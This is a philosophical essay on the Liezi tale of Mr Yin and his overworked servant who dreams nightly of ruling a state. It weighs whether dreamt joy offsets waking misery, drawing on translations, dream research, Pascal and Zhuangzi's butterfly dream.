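# The dreaming servant in the Liezi: a Chinese counterpart to the experience machine

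## The story and the book it comes from

The *Liezi* (列子, or *Lieh-tzu* in the older spelling) is a classic of Daoism, the Chinese tradition that advises people to live in accord with the Way, the natural course of all things. Its third chapter, "King Mu of Zhou", contains a short story about Mr Yin, who has wealth and rank, and his exhausted old servant. The servant toils all day and dreams every night that he rules a state, while Mr Yin dreams every night that he is a slave. When somebody pities the servant, he answers that he has nothing to complain of, because his nights make up for his days. The story raises the question of whether happiness counts for as much when the events a person is happy about are not taking place. Western philosophers usually meet this question in the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine gives a person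 any experiences they want while they float in a tank.

### The two dreamers

Giles (1912), in *Taoist Teachings from the Book of Lieh Tzu*, and Graham (1960), in *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, translate the story in different words but with almost the same plot. Mr Yin of Zhou runs a huge estate and gives his workers no rest from dawn to dusk. (Yin, 尹, is a family name, unrelated to the yin of yin and yang or to the Yin dynasty.) One of the workers is an old man whose muscles have no strength left, and Mr Yin drives him all the harder. By day the old man groans as he works. At night he sleeps soundly from exhaustion, and every night he dreams that he is lord of a state. He rules the people and controls the whole government. He goes on excursions, gives banquets, enjoys his palaces and does whatever he likes, and his joy is beyond compare. Then he wakes up and is a servant again.

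An unnamed person tries to console him for having to work so hard. The old man replies that a human life lasts a hundred years, split equally between day and night. He admits that his life as a bondman by day is bitter, but by night he is a prince and nothing compares with his joy. In Graham's version, he asks, "Why should I complain?"

The story then turns to the master, Mr Yin, who is so worn out in body and mind by business and the care of the family property that he too falls into an exhausted sleep. Every night he dreams that he is a slave, running every sort of menial errand and being scolded and beaten for every fault people can find. He mutters and groans in his sleep and gets no relief until dawn. He consults a friend, who tells him that his distinguished position and more than ample property put him far above other people. The friend says that his dreams of slavery are only ease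 giving way to toil, as it regularly does, and asks whether he expects to have things his way both awake and asleep. In response, Mr Yin lightens the servants' work and cuts down the business that has been worrying him, and his illness eases.

The servant dreams of ruling a country, which is much more than Mr Yin has, so the two men do not simply trade places at night. The story is easy to misremember that way, and Graham comes close to doing so when he sums it up as one of a slave who dreams he is a rich man and a rich man who dreams he is a slave. The servant's nights are the only pleasant part of either man's life. Mr Yin is rich but anxious by day, and the friend who congratulates him on his rank and property does not ask whether he enjoys them.

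Mr Yin also never learns what his servant dreams. The old man tells a sympathiser how he weighs his days against his nights, Mr Yin tells a friend about his nightmares, and nobody connects the two accounts. The friend does not mention the servants, so Mr Yin decides for himself to go easier on them, and the storyteller gives no motive beyond the friend's advice. The story follows Mr Yin's health to the end but does not say whether the old man still dreams of being king once his work is lighter. If exhaustion caused those dreams, the lighter work may have ended them. He may equally have kept them and gained bearable days as well.

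### The Chinese wording

The most important phrase in the original is the friend's remark about toil and ease: 苦逸之復，數之常也. Word for word, it means something like "the return of hardship and ease is the constant rule of *shu*". Chinese Notes, in its *Glossary and Vocabulary for Liezi 列子, 卷第三 周穆王篇 Chapter 3*, lists "number", "fate" and "rule" among the senses of *shu* (數), and all of them could apply here. Graham has "fortune righting itself", and Giles writes of "the proper balance in human destiny". Both translations imply that hardship and ease balance out, but the Chinese wording is weaker. 復 is a going back or a return, and 常 is what is regular or constant, so the friend may mean only that ease and toil alternate, not that they come in equal amounts. Graham's introduction to the chapter leans towards this weaker reading, since he describes Daoists and Confucians alike as assuming that joy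 and misery alternate like day and night.

The friend's last question (若欲覺夢兼之，豈可得邪) is how Mr Yin could hope to have both waking and dreaming. Giles expands it into a wish that the dreams should be "as pleasant as your waking moments". This implies that Mr Yin's days are pleasant, which fits poorly with the earlier description of him as weary in mind and body (心形俱疲). Graham stays closer to the original with "to have it both ways, dreaming as well as awake".

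The story gives better evidence for the servant's joy. The phrase 其樂無比, "the joy is beyond compare", occurs twice, first in the narration of the dream and then in the old man's reply. The narrator thus confirms what the servant reports, so he is not just putting a brave face on things or misremembering his dreams. He says of his days 苦則苦矣, roughly "bitter they are, no doubt about it", using the same word, 苦, that the friend later uses for toil. He still minds his work, but he thinks that the joy of his dreams outweighs it or at least makes up for it.

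In this story, 昔昔 means "night after night", although 昔 by itself usually refers to the past. Both men have their dreams every night. Real dreams don't recur so regularly, and this regularity is part of what makes the story a thought experiment rather than an anecdote.

The Chinese is less definite than either English version on two smaller points. Giles has Mr Yin fall seriously ill from his dreams, while Graham at first calls him only "distressed". The original verb, 病, can mean either. Giles also has Mr Yin lighten "his servant's toil", while Graham has him ease his demands on "the servants". Classical Chinese nouns do not mark number, so 役夫 could mean the old man or the whole workforce. The same word introduces the old man at the beginning, which slightly favours Giles.

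### The book and its date

The book takes its name from Master Lie (Liezi in Chinese), about whom very little is certain. Later stories picture him as a sage who travelled by riding the wind. Giles, who gives his full name as Lie Yukou, places him in the state of Zheng shortly before 398 BCE. Graham doubted that he had existed, and found some indications of a date around 600 BCE and others of a date around 400 BCE. A third translator, Cleary (2009), calls him "an obscure individual of unproven identity or existence" in *The Book of Master Lie*. The book is a collection of stories, sayings and short essays in eight chapters, each loosely arranged around a theme. The third is about dream and illusion, and Giles called it "Dreams".

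Han dynasty librarians listed a *Liezi* in their catalogue in the first century BCE, so a book with that title existed in antiquity. Scholars dispute whether the text we have today is that book. The earliest surviving commentary is by Zhang Zhan, an official of the fourth century CE. By Giles's dating, he lived more than seven hundred years after Master Lie, which left plenty of time for the text to be rewritten.

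Giles accepted that many editors had worked on the *Liezi* and added to it, but held that Master Lie's immediate disciples had probably written down a considerable part of it, earlier than the genuine parts of the *Zhuangzi*, the other great Daoist collection of stories. He pointed out that the *Liezi* treats Confucius with much more respect than the *Zhuangzi* does, and argued that it should be the older book because the quarrel between Daoists and Confucians grew worse with time. His view also had support from the scholars who compiled the imperial catalogue of the eighteenth century. They had rejected an older theory that Zhuangzi invented Master Lie and that the book was a later forgery.

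Graham drew the opposite conclusion from the same politeness. By his account, the early Daoists sometimes mocked Confucius and sometimes claimed him as an ally, and the *Liezi* only does the latter because its author was writing after Confucianism had won official recognition. The politeness therefore fits either date, which greatly weakens Giles's argument. In 1960, before publishing his own evidence, Graham reported that most scholars in China had come to favour a date as late as 300 CE, though he agreed that the book contains material from the third century BCE. A Flickr page titled *Know how to content itself of that we possess* summarises one of his later arguments, that Zhang Zhan can hardly have composed the text because his commentary sometimes misunderstands it, and that his father or grandfather more likely directed the work.

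Mou Zhongjian (牟鍾鑒, 2007) argues in *《列子》與《列子注》之我見* that the text preserves some passages of a *Liezi* from before the Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BCE, and that Zhang Zhan edited the book and so brought it into circulation. Like Graham, Mou rules Zhang out as the author, but Mou's reason is that the ideas in Zhang's commentary differ plainly from those in the text. Mou places the thought of the finished book between that of Xiang Xiu and Guo Xiang, two philosophers of the third and early fourth centuries CE, which is close to Graham's date. The book therefore seems most likely to be a late compilation with some old material in it, but arguments about the whole book cannot date a single story, and the story of Mr Yin and his servant could belong to the old material or the later material.

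If the chapter took its present form around 300 CE, its author could have known Buddhism, which had reached China by then and teaches that the world of the senses is in some way illusory. Zhang Zhan remarks in his preface, which Zhou Daxing (周大興) quotes and discusses in *《列子》與佛經*, that the book's ideas often bear comparison with the Buddhist scriptures, although their general drift is that of Laozi and Zhuangzi. One of the ideas he lists, that waking and dreaming are on a par (生覺與化夢等情), fits the servant's case very well. This similarity does not prove that the author borrowed from Buddhism. Graham thought that Buddhist influence might well explain why dreams, an occasional fancy in earlier Daoist writing, fill an entire chapter here. He still found the treatment purely Daoist, because nothing in the chapter implies that living people can or should wake from the dream. Indian systems, as he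 describes them, compare life to a dream mostly to show that no joy is real and no achievement lasts. Nobody in the story of Mr Yin draws that moral. The servant takes his joy at night as seriously as his misery by day, and the friend does not tell Mr Yin to ignore his nightmares as mere dreams.

### Pleasure in the *Liezi*

The *Liezi* teaches at least two things about pleasure, which makes it hard to interpret the story by the book's teaching. The seventh chapter, "Yang Zhu", recommends enjoying life while it lasts and attributes this advice to Yang Zhu, a thinker of the fourth century BCE who appears elsewhere in the book as an ordinary Daoist. The other chapters praise emptiness, a still and receptive mind that has given up imposing its preferences on the world. Graham found the hedonism of "Yang Zhu" inconsistent with the rest, and Giles omitted the chapter from his selection.

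Liao Yuzheng (廖育正, 2025), in *《列子》是「冲虛真經」嗎？*, argues that the "Yang Zhu" chapter and the rest of the *Liezi* belong together. The book has been called the "True Scripture of Emptiness" since the Tang dynasty, and Liao thinks the name would suit it well enough without "Yang Zhu". With that chapter included, Liao argues, the book upholds both emptiness and desire and calls its own teachings into question, but the two ideas share a common root in its thought. Graham's later work gives this reading some indirect support. In the preface to the 1990 edition of his translation, quoted on the Flickr page, he says he looked for differences of style between "Yang Zhu" and the rest and was surprised to find none. One person may therefore have shaped the whole book, though a single compiler could also have collected conflicting opinions.

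Even if Liao is right that the eight chapters share a tension, a reader cannot take from it a ready-made verdict on the servant's happiness. The servant's chapter opens with a warning against one easy verdict. King Mu tours a magician's palace in the clouds and makes a long journey in search of enjoyment, then sighs that he has neglected virtue for pleasure and that later generations will blame him. A few pages later, the old servant dreams of banquets and palaces every night, and no one blames him.

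The *Liezi* does not supply a theory of well-being, so some modern terms are useful. Well-being is how good a life is for the person who lives it, which may differ from how admirable the life is or how much it benefits others. On a mental-state view, well-being depends only on how a life feels from the inside, so two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people living them, whatever is going on around them. Hedonism, the best-known view of this kind, holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. "Pleasure" here covers every sort of enjoyment, from food and drink to the satisfaction of governing a country well. Rank and property then matter only through the enjoyment they bring or the suffering they prevent, so by that standard Mr Yin's friend was counting the wrong things. Hedonism in this sense is a claim about what makes a life go well,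 not advice to pursue pleasure like that in "Yang Zhu", and a hedonist could consistently think that people who pursue pleasure seldom get much of it.

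## Whether happy nights make up for wretched days

The old servant answers his sympathiser with an argument. Written out in full, the servant's reckoning goes like this:

1. Half of a person's life is day and half is night.
2. His own days are bitter and his nights are joyful.
3. Joy in a dream counts for as much as joy awake.
4. So he has nothing to complain of.

The servant never says that dreamt joy counts for as much as waking joy, but his argument fails without that assumption. A hedonist who weighs pleasures and pains only by how strong they are and how long they last would accept it. People who think dreams are less real than waking life would object, as would people who mind that the servant does not really rule anybody. But his reckoning also has problems that should worry a hedonist, starting with the arithmetic.

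### Half of life

Averaged over a year, day and night each take up about half the time, but the servant's joy comes from dreaming, and nobody dreams from dusk to dawn. Whether his nights make up for his days therefore depends on how much he sleeps and dreams. Just before it introduces Mr Yin, the *Liezi* describes countries where people sleep for very different lengths of time. In Graham's translation, the people of Ku-mang wake only once in fifty days, the people of Fu-lo never sleep, and the people of the Central Kingdom (China) alternate between waking and sleeping. A bondman with the servant's dreams would do extremely well in Ku-mang, but in Fu-lo he would have no dreams to set against his days.

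Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) write in *A dream EEG and mentation database* that healthy adults spend a third of their lives asleep and dream for only part of that time. The table below shows how much this matters, assuming for illustration that an hour of toil is worth −10 units and an hour of joyful dreaming +10.

| Bad hours awake | Joyful hours dreaming | Total | Intensity the dreams need to break even |
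|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | the same as the toil |
| 16 | 8 | −80 | twice the toil |
| 16 | 5 | −110 | about three times the toil |
| 16 | 2 | −140 | eight times the toil |

Only the top row matches the servant's own description. In the bottom row he sleeps for eight hours but dreams for only two, so he would have to gain 80 units of happiness an hour while dreaming to offset 160 units of misery.

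Popular sources usually estimate that people dream for about two hours a night. Sleep Foundation's *How Long Do Dreams Last?* gives that figure, and an older psychology textbook, Macmillan's *4.4 Dreams and Mental Activity During Sleep*, says "almost two hours", or about a quarter of the night. This is roughly the time people spend in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, which researchers once thought was the only stage with regular dreams. More recent work suggests a higher figure. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, reviewed 69 studies in which researchers woke people up and asked what they had just experienced. On average, people could describe something after 83% of awakenings from REM sleep and 60% of awakenings from other stages. If REM sleep takes up two hours out of eight, these rates imply about five hours of experience a night (0.83 × 2 + 0.60 × 6 ≈ 5.3). Wong and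 colleagues give a range of 40–60% for the other stages, and at 40% the total would be about four hours. Robert Stickgold, a sleep researcher at Harvard, guesses in *Why Our Dreams Can Be So Wild* that people dream for about 70% of the night, or about five and a half hours.

These figures are rough, and most of the hours they add are probably not much like banquets in a palace. Three quarters of the studies in Stucky's review asked people what had been going through their minds, so a stray thought counted as well as a dream. Macmillan's textbook separates dreams from "sleep thinking", which it describes as vague and bland. But people may also dream more than they report. Stucky found that people remembered more when researchers called them by name than when an alarm woke them, which suggests that some of those with nothing to report had forgotten their dreams. A hedonist should count forgotten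 dreams too, since forgetting a pleasure later doesn't make it less pleasant at the time. Sikka and Gross (2023) point out in *Affect Across the Wake-Sleep Cycle* that nobody yet knows whether people dream throughout sleep or only for parts of it.

The table's figure for waking hours is also rough. The old man works from dawn to dusk, and if his few waking hours after dark are neither good nor bad, he has twelve bad hours to make up for rather than sixteen. Eight hours of joyful dreaming would still leave him at −40, on the most generous assumption about how much he dreams. Unless he dreams for twelve hours a night, his dreams must be much more intense than his days to make up for them.

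### Bitter days and joyful nights

In the story, the servant's happy nights may well make up for his wretched days. He and the narrator both call his joy beyond compare, and nobody says that about his toil. If an hour as ruler is three times as good as an hour of labour is bad, five hours of dreaming make up for fifteen hours of labour. Readers can't check that ratio, because the storyteller simply stipulates the joy. But the servant starts from a general remark about human life, so it is fair to ask whether other people could make the same argument.

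For most people, dreams seem to be poor compensation for bad days. Elce, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams*, had 207 Italian adults record what was in their minds when they woke each morning for two weeks, and again once a day when prompted by text message. Three language models then rated the transcripts, scoring the dreams as only slightly higher than the waking experiences in emotional arousal and as more negative in tone. Such ratings probably understate how emotional and how positive dreams are. Sikka and Gross report that when other people or computer programs analyse written dreams, only about a third appear to contain any emotion, and it is mostly negative. When dreamers rate their own dreams, most are emotional, and the good and bad feelings are closer to balance or even lean towards the good. Even so, Sikka and Gross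 conclude that feelings in dreams are less positive than in waking life, with more fear and anger. None of this research measures how many times stronger one feeling is than another, which the servant's sum requires, but it gives no sign that ordinary dreams are three or eight times as good as a hard day is bad.

The pairing of bad days with good nights is also unusual. *The words of our inner worlds*, a study of the language in reports of dreams and mind-wandering, found that people who were worse off in waking life used more words of anxiety in describing their dreams. An older hypothesis fits the servant better. *Impact of Pre-Sleep Visual Media Exposure on Dreams*, a review of experiments, describes it as the idea that dreams introduce content missing from waking life. The servant, who has no power, dreams of having it, and Mr Yin, who has never had to run errands, dreams of running them.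 But the missing content can be unpleasant, as it is in Mr Yin's dream, so even this hypothesis doesn't imply that wretched people will have happy nights.

The reckoning also counts days and nights separately, though they affect each other. Scarpelli (2026), in *Emotional regulation or just continuity?*, discusses a large study of dream diaries by Baber and colleagues, who linked joy in dreams with better moods the next day and fear in dreams with worse moods the next morning. If this holds for the old man, his dreams do him some good by day as well. He also remembers them, and can look forward to the next one while he works. But the contrast could just as easily make his days worse. Every morning he goes from a throne to forced labour, which he might find easier to bear if he had never dreamed of a palace. The story does not settle this. A hedonist could still add up his hours as he feels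 them, but the sum would not show how much better or worse his days would be without the dreams.

### Pascal's artisan

In the *Pensées*, a collection of notes found after his death, the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) imagined a man very like the servant. Labourdette (2016) gives the passage in English in *Thought 381*. Pascal says that if we dreamed the same thing every night, it would affect us as much as the things we see every day. He thinks that a craftsman who was sure of dreaming for twelve hours every night that he was king would be "almost as happy" as a king who dreamed for twelve hours every night that he was a craftsman.

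Pascal's "almost" is easier to assess with symbols. Let an hour as king be worth *k* and an hour as craftsman *a*, and let *d* be the weight of a dreamt hour compared with a waking one. Over a day and a night, the craftsman's total is 12*a* + 12*dk* and the king's is 12*k* + 12*da*, so the king is ahead by 12(*k* − *a*)(1 − *d*). If dreams count in full, *d* is 1 and the two men are equally happy. If *k* is 10, *a* is 2 and *d* is 0.9, the king has 141.6 and the craftsman 132, which fits "almost" fairly well. Pascal does not explain the small shortfall. His opening sentence implies that there should be none, since he says there that a repeated dream would affect us as much as what we see by day.

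Pascal thinks real dreams affect us much less than this because they all differ, and even a single dream keeps changing, while waking life is continuous. He adds that waking life changes too, but less abruptly, except on rare occasions such as when we travel, when we say we seem to be dreaming. This reason for discounting dreams hardly applies to the servant, who rules the same state every night. If Pascal is right about repeated dreams, the servant can claim that his joy affects him nearly as much as a real ruler's would.

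Some doubt remains, because the old man is lord of a state every night but the story does not say whether each dream continues from the last. A real ruler remembers yesterday's decisions and has to live with them. If the servant instead starts each night with no past, his dream repeats but lacks the continuity that Pascal thought important. Pascal also stipulates that his craftsman dreams for twelve hours a night, so the craftsman does not share the servant's problem of short nights.

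Pascal's passage also leaves out the daytime misery that makes the servant's case hard. The craftsman has an ordinary working life, and nothing suggests that he is miserable. Pascal compares two people's happiness and never claims that joy at night cancels out suffering by day. His next example is closer to Mr Yin. Pascal says that if we dreamed every night that enemies were pursuing us, we would suffer almost as much as if it were true, and would dread going to sleep as people dread waking up to real misfortunes. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts the servant's reckoning can't dismiss Mr Yin's nightmares as only dreams.

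### Whether the two men lead the same life

Graham goes further than Pascal. In his introduction to the chapter, he writes that a slave who dreamed every night of being rich "would lead the same life" as a rich man who dreamed every night of being a slave. He offers this as one of several parables meant to break down the division between illusion and reality. On a mental-state view, the claim is true if the two men dream for exactly half of their lives. At 10 units an hour, each then has 120 good units and 120 bad ones a day. But if they are awake for sixteen hours and dream for eight, the slave ends the day at −80 and the rich man at +80, so the man who is rich while awake has a much better life.

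It would be a coincidence if the two men's lives in the *Liezi* came out equal, and the text gives no reason to think that they do, because Mr Yin's days are unpleasant too. Suppose the servant's days are at −10 an hour and his nights at +10, while Mr Yin's days are at −5 and his nights as a slave at −10. With days and nights of twelve hours each, the servant's total is 0 and Mr Yin's is −180. If they dream for only eight hours, the totals are −80 and −160. With eight hours of dreaming and the same values for their dreams, Mr Yin is worse off than his servant whenever his own waking hours are unpleasant on balance, even slightly. The comparison turns in his favour as they dream less, and a reader who thinks he rather enjoys being rich may put him ahead anyway.

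Mr Yin's friend could accept that the two lives are equal, since he says that Mr Yin's nights of slavery are the regular return of toil after ease. If this means that ease and toil balance in every life, which is the principle of compensation, then the friend is describing a law under which a man who has ease must also have toil. The servant seems to agree that days and nights balance, but he judges only his own life, which he finds acceptable overall. He does not say that his joy had to come with suffering, or that anybody else's life must balance.

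The servant's reckoning and his friend's law of compensation have different implications if the servant's days improve. Suppose Mr Yin halves the old man's load, so that his days go from −10 to −5 an hour while his nights stay at +10. With twelve hours of each, his total rises from 0 to +60. By his own reckoning, he is better off and has even less to complain of. By the law of compensation, the gain cannot last, because something else, most likely his dreams, has to get worse to offset it. If the friend were right, treating the servant more kindly would therefore be pointless, but on the servant's reckoning there is good reason to do it.

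The end of the story fits the friend's law badly. Mr Yin cuts back the business that has been worrying him, which makes his days easier. Under strict compensation his nights should then get worse, but his illness eases instead. A defender of the friend could answer that Mr Yin lost something else, since he gave up some of his servants' work and a little of his high standing over other people. But this answer counts rank and property as ease whether or not Mr Yin enjoys them. If only feelings count, his life already breaks the law before he changes anything, because he is weary by day and tormented at night. The friend's remark is more plausible if it means only that ease and toil alternate, but then it doesn't support the servant either.

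### Whether the servant has a complaint

Even if the servant has weighed his days and nights correctly, it does not follow that he has nothing to complain about. If his pleasures and pains cancel out, a hedonist would value his life exactly as much as dreamless sleep from birth to death. If his dreams are so intense that pleasure comes out well ahead, he has good reason to be glad that he is alive, but he may still have a complaint against Mr Yin. A worker who wins a lottery is better off over the year even if his employer withholds his wages, but the employer still owes him the money. Likewise, the servant's joy at night does not come from Mr Yin and does not excuse how Mr Yin treats him.

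The reckoning has worse results as a standard for how to treat people. If the servant's dreams became twice as good, at +20 an hour, while his days stayed at −10, twelve hours of each would leave him 120 units ahead. Mr Yin could then make the work twice as hard, bringing the servant back to zero, and hear the same reply, that the days are bitter but the nights make up for them. If a master could buy a drug that gave his servants happy dreams, then the better it worked, the harder he could drive them, and by this standard none of them would have grounds for complaint.

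This is close to a well-known worry about using contentment to measure how well off people are. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed it through the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People who cannot get something may stop wanting it, and then their satisfaction is poor evidence of whether they are well treated. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The Indian economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people who have long been poor or oppressed and who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could hardly go on otherwise. If we judge only by how satisfied they feel, their deprivation looks much smaller than it is.

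Unlike Elster's fox, the old servant does not pretend that freedom or rest would be worthless to him, and he openly calls his days bitter. His desires have not shrunk to fit his position either, since he delights in palaces and banquets every night. But his judgement of his life as a whole has adapted. Sen's worry applies to that judgement, because someone who asked the old man only whether he was content would record that he was, and would miss his groaning and weak muscles. A hedonist need not make the mistake of inferring that, because the servant's life is good enough on the whole, nobody should treat him better. Lighter work would spare him pain whatever he dreams at night, so a hedonist has a reason to want it for him even when his pleasures already outweigh his pains.

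It may be unfair to judge the old man's answer as a theory of justice. He is answering someone who feels sorry for him, and he has no obvious way to make Mr Yin relent, so it may be sensible for him to think about the nights. It would be different if Mr Yin used the same words to excuse himself, but in the story he never hears them.

The story ends with Mr Yin easing the old servant's work, which partly answers the charge that the story teaches the oppressed to put up with ill-treatment. But he does this for the sake of his own health, not because the servant is exhausted or out of a sense of justice. If Mr Yin had slept well, he would have had no reason to change anything.

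## Whether a dream is less real than waking life, and Zhuangzi's butterfly

The servant assumes that joy in a dream counts for as much as joy in waking life. The usual objection is that dreams are not real, and most of the "King Mu" chapter is about whether that is true.

### How the chapter explains dreams

According to the chapter's theory, people meet things with the body when awake and with the spirit when dreaming. Waking has eight signs, which Graham translates as events and actions, gain and loss, sorrow and joy, birth and death. The six kinds of dream are normal dreams and those due to alarm, thinking, memory, rejoicing and fear. Joy is on both lists, so people can't tell from joy alone whether they are awake. *A Reconstruction of Arguments on the Relationship Between Dreaming and Awakening* (2024) traces the theory to a line in the *Zhuangzi*. The University of Hawaii's *Zhuangzi's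 Butterfly Dream* quotes Burton Watson's translation of the line: in sleep "men's spirits go visiting", and in waking hours "their bodies hustle".

The chapter also lists causes for particular dreams. People who overeat dream of giving presents, and starving people dream of receiving them. These dreams resemble those in Mr Yin's household, where master and servant also dream of the reverse of what they have. Someone who falls asleep lying on a belt dreams of snakes. According to the chapter, people who know where their dreams come from will find nothing startling in them.

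But the belt example makes the theory less even-handed than it looks. A man who dreams of a snake because of his belt has not met a snake, in body or in spirit. If exhaustion similarly causes the servant's dream, his spirit has met his own tiredness and mistaken it for a throne. He makes no such mistake about his work when he is awake. Graham's translation also distinguishes between the two kinds of meeting. When the spirit chances on something, we dream, but when the body encounters it, "it happens".

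### Stories that level dreaming and waking

The stories make dreaming and waking seem more equal than the theory does. King Mu's stay in the cloud palace seems to him to last twenty or thirty years. The magician then takes him to a region of glaring light and noise, which frightens the king so much that he asks to go back. He wakes in his own palace, where his wine has not yet cooled and his courtiers tell him that he has only been sitting there, absorbed in something. The magician explains that they made a journey of the spirit, and asks why the place where the king stayed should be any different from his own palace. He thinks the king distrusts sudden and temporary things because he is used to permanent ones. In the next episode, a teacher of magic similarly says that conjured things vanish at once and created things last a long time, but both come to an end.

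How long a pleasure lasts matters to a hedonist. King Mu's pleasure seemed to him to last for decades, but judging by his wine, only minutes had passed. If felt time is what counts, a short dream could contain much more joy than its length by the clock would suggest, and the shortness of the servant's nights would matter less. But perhaps the king only had the impression that decades had passed, in which case he had much less than decades of pleasure.

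The people of Ku-mang, who wake once in fifty days, think that what they do in dreams is real and what they see awake is unreal. The people of China think the opposite. Each people trusts the state it spends more time in, or at least the state in which it gets things done. This may explain their confidence, but it doesn't show that both are right. The people of Ku-mang also neither eat nor wear clothes, so they can ignore waking life without harm, while a Chinese peasant who trusted dreams as they do would starve.

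The story of the deer is about people who cannot tell which events they dreamed. A woodcutter in Zheng kills a deer, hides it in a ditch, fails to find the place again and decides that he must have dreamed it. A passer-by overhears him talking to himself about it, finds the deer and takes it home. He tells his wife that the woodcutter's dream was true, and she suggests that he dreamed the woodcutter. That night the woodcutter dreams of the hiding place and of the man who took the deer, and the next morning he finds the man and takes him to court. The Chief Justice proposes dividing the deer between them. The lord of Zheng asks whether the Chief Justice is going to dream that he has divided it. The Prime Minister replies that only the legendary Yellow Emperor or Confucius could tell dreaming from waking, and that both are gone.

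Readers know more than the judge, because the narrator has told them that the woodcutter really killed the deer. So the story shows that people can lose track of what they dreamed, but not that there is no fact about what they dreamed. Everyone in the case also agrees that there is a deer. The man who found it tells his wife that he has it and doesn't care which of them was dreaming, but he would care if he had only dreamed the deer, since he couldn't eat it. The servant's joy is different, because he has it during the night and it doesn't matter that he can't take it with him in the morning.

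### Equal reality and equal value

Graham points out that if being awake is no more real than dreaming, then dreaming must be just as real as being awake. People who hear that life is a dream tend to draw a different conclusion, that life matters less than they thought. He thinks the chapter gives dreaming and waking equal weight throughout, except where the teacher of magic calls everything that lives an illusion.

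Graham's inference is sound, but it leaves open how real either state is. If both are fully real, the servant truly governs a state every night, and nobody can object that his joy rests on a falsehood. But his subjects would then be as real as Mr Yin's workers and would suffer if he governed badly, and nobody in the story thinks of the dream that way. If both are equally unreal, his joy is no worse founded than Mr Yin's satisfaction with his property, but his toil is an illusion too, and he may not need anything to make up for it. He could answer that illusory toil hurts as much as real toil, but then illusory joy should please as much as real joy, and it no longer matters how real either is.

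A hedonist would reach this conclusion without the metaphysics. Two experiences can be equally real and still differ in value, as a toothache and a good meal do. A dream and a waking experience could also be equally valuable even if what the person is happy about exists only in the waking one. Someone who laughs at a joke in a dream has really been amused, although nobody told a joke. The servant's case depends on the claim that a feeling has the same value whatever it is about, and the chapter's stories do not establish that.

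The last story in the chapter is a good test of this claim. A man born in Yan but raised elsewhere is going home in old age. On the way, his companions point to a mound in another state and tell him it is his father's tomb. He weeps, and they roar with laughter and tell him the truth. When he reaches the real tomb, he feels less grief. His first grief was just as real a feeling, but he is embarrassed by it, presumably because it had nothing to do with his father. A pure hedonist has no reason to prefer grief at the right tomb. Anyone who does prefer it wants contact with reality, as Nozick thought most people do.

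The chapter's model of how to live is the True Man of old, rather than the servant or Mr Yin. The True Man forgot himself when awake and did not dream when asleep. According to the chapter, imagination and dreaming diminish by themselves when the spirit is concentrated. Mr Yin takes a small step in this direction when he cuts down the business that worries him, but the servant goes on dreaming of palaces. The *Zhuangzi* also has dreamless sages. Cheng Xuanying, a Tang dynasty (618–907) Daoist priest who wrote a commentary on it, explained that emotions and consciousness cause dreams, so people with few worries seldom dream.

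This ideal does not rank waking above dreaming, because the True Man lets go of both. Another character in the chapter, Hua-tzu, loses his memory in middle age and is furious with the Confucian who cures him. He complains that the gains and losses, joys and sorrows of twenty or thirty years have all come back to him. Gain, loss, joy and sorrow are four of the eight signs of being awake. If the True Man's life contained no pleasure or pain at all, a hedonist would think it no better than dreamless sleep. But Graham describes Daoists as finding a joy beneath ordinary joy and sorrow, which comes from living in accord with the Way. A hedonist could value that joy highly, and it would not depend on whether a person was awake or dreaming.

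### The butterfly dream

The most famous dream in Chinese philosophy comes at the end of the second chapter of the *Zhuangzi*. Zhuang Zhou, the fourth-century BCE philosopher also known as Zhuangzi ("Master Zhuang"), dreams that he is a butterfly, fluttering happily and doing as it likes, with no idea that it is Zhuang Zhou. Suddenly he wakes up, and he is unmistakably Zhuang Zhou. But he doesn't know whether he is Zhuang Zhou who dreamed he was a butterfly, or a butterfly dreaming it is Zhuang Zhou.

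Two short sentences follow, which Barmé (2024) prints in Chinese and in two translations in *Am I a Butterfly?*. In Watson's translation, the first is "Between Zhuang Zhou and a butterfly there must be some distinction!" and the second names this "the Transformation of Things" (物化). Graham left out both sentences when he quoted the passage in his introduction to the *Liezi* chapter, and without them the story seems to be only about doubt.

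Writers interpret the phrase 物化 differently. Zhong Shuhe, a Chinese editor and essayist whose comment Barmé translates, takes it as a term for death. The philosopher Zhihua Yao, quoted in Hertogh's *Turn to Butterfly Dream* (2023), reads it as "to transform (into) a thing" and calls this alienation, because Zhuang Zhou and the butterfly each turn the other into an object.

### Waking as insight

Much of the dispute over the butterfly depends on a speech earlier in the same chapter. The speaker says that people who dream of drinking wine may weep in the morning, and people who dream of weeping may go out hunting. While they dream, they don't know that they are dreaming. He adds that some day there will be a great awakening, when we will know "that this is all a great dream".

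In 1960 Graham took this awakening to be death. In the same speech, Lady Li weeps when an army carries her off to a king's palace but later regrets her tears, and the speaker wonders whether the dead likewise regret having clung to life. On this reading, life is a dream that lasts until death. The butterfly does not point to any deeper reality, and Zhuang Zhou may simply be a butterfly. In a 1981 comment that Barmé reprints, Graham calls the distinction between waking and dreaming "another false dichotomy", because nobody who draws it can tell which state they are in now.

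In *The Butterfly, the Mole and the Sage*, Allinson (2009) argues that waking up stands for insight. He says the story would be pointless if Zhuang Zhou learned nothing by waking, and a mole or a bat would then have suited it better than a butterfly. A butterfly starts as an ugly worm and changes once, for the better. Allinson's main evidence is the great awakening, which he takes as a promise that people will one day be able to tell illusion from reality. He sees no reason to think it means death.

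Allinson criticizes Graham's remark that nothing implies living people can or should wake from their dream, which another philosopher, Jung Lee, had quoted to support a reading of the butterfly. But Graham made that remark about the *Liezi*. By 1981 he accepted that Daoists compare our ordinary picture of the world with a dream from which the sage awakens, and held only that the butterfly story makes a different point. Allinson almost grants this in a note, where he concedes that the butterfly story can suggest confusion when read alone. He proposes moving the story earlier in the chapter, or rearranging its sentences, so that it does not end in confusion. Having to alter the text in this way counts heavily against his interpretation. The image of the butterfly doesn't help much either, because Zhuang Zhou stops being a butterfly when he wakes, so if the butterfly stands for the higher state,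 waking returns him to a lower one.

The speech about the great awakening is better evidence for Allinson, but the speaker admits that he is also dreaming when he tells others that they are dreaming. The translators also disagree about how confident he is. Watson writes "someday there will be a great awakening", while Brook Ziporyn's version begins with "Perhaps".

### The sceptical reading

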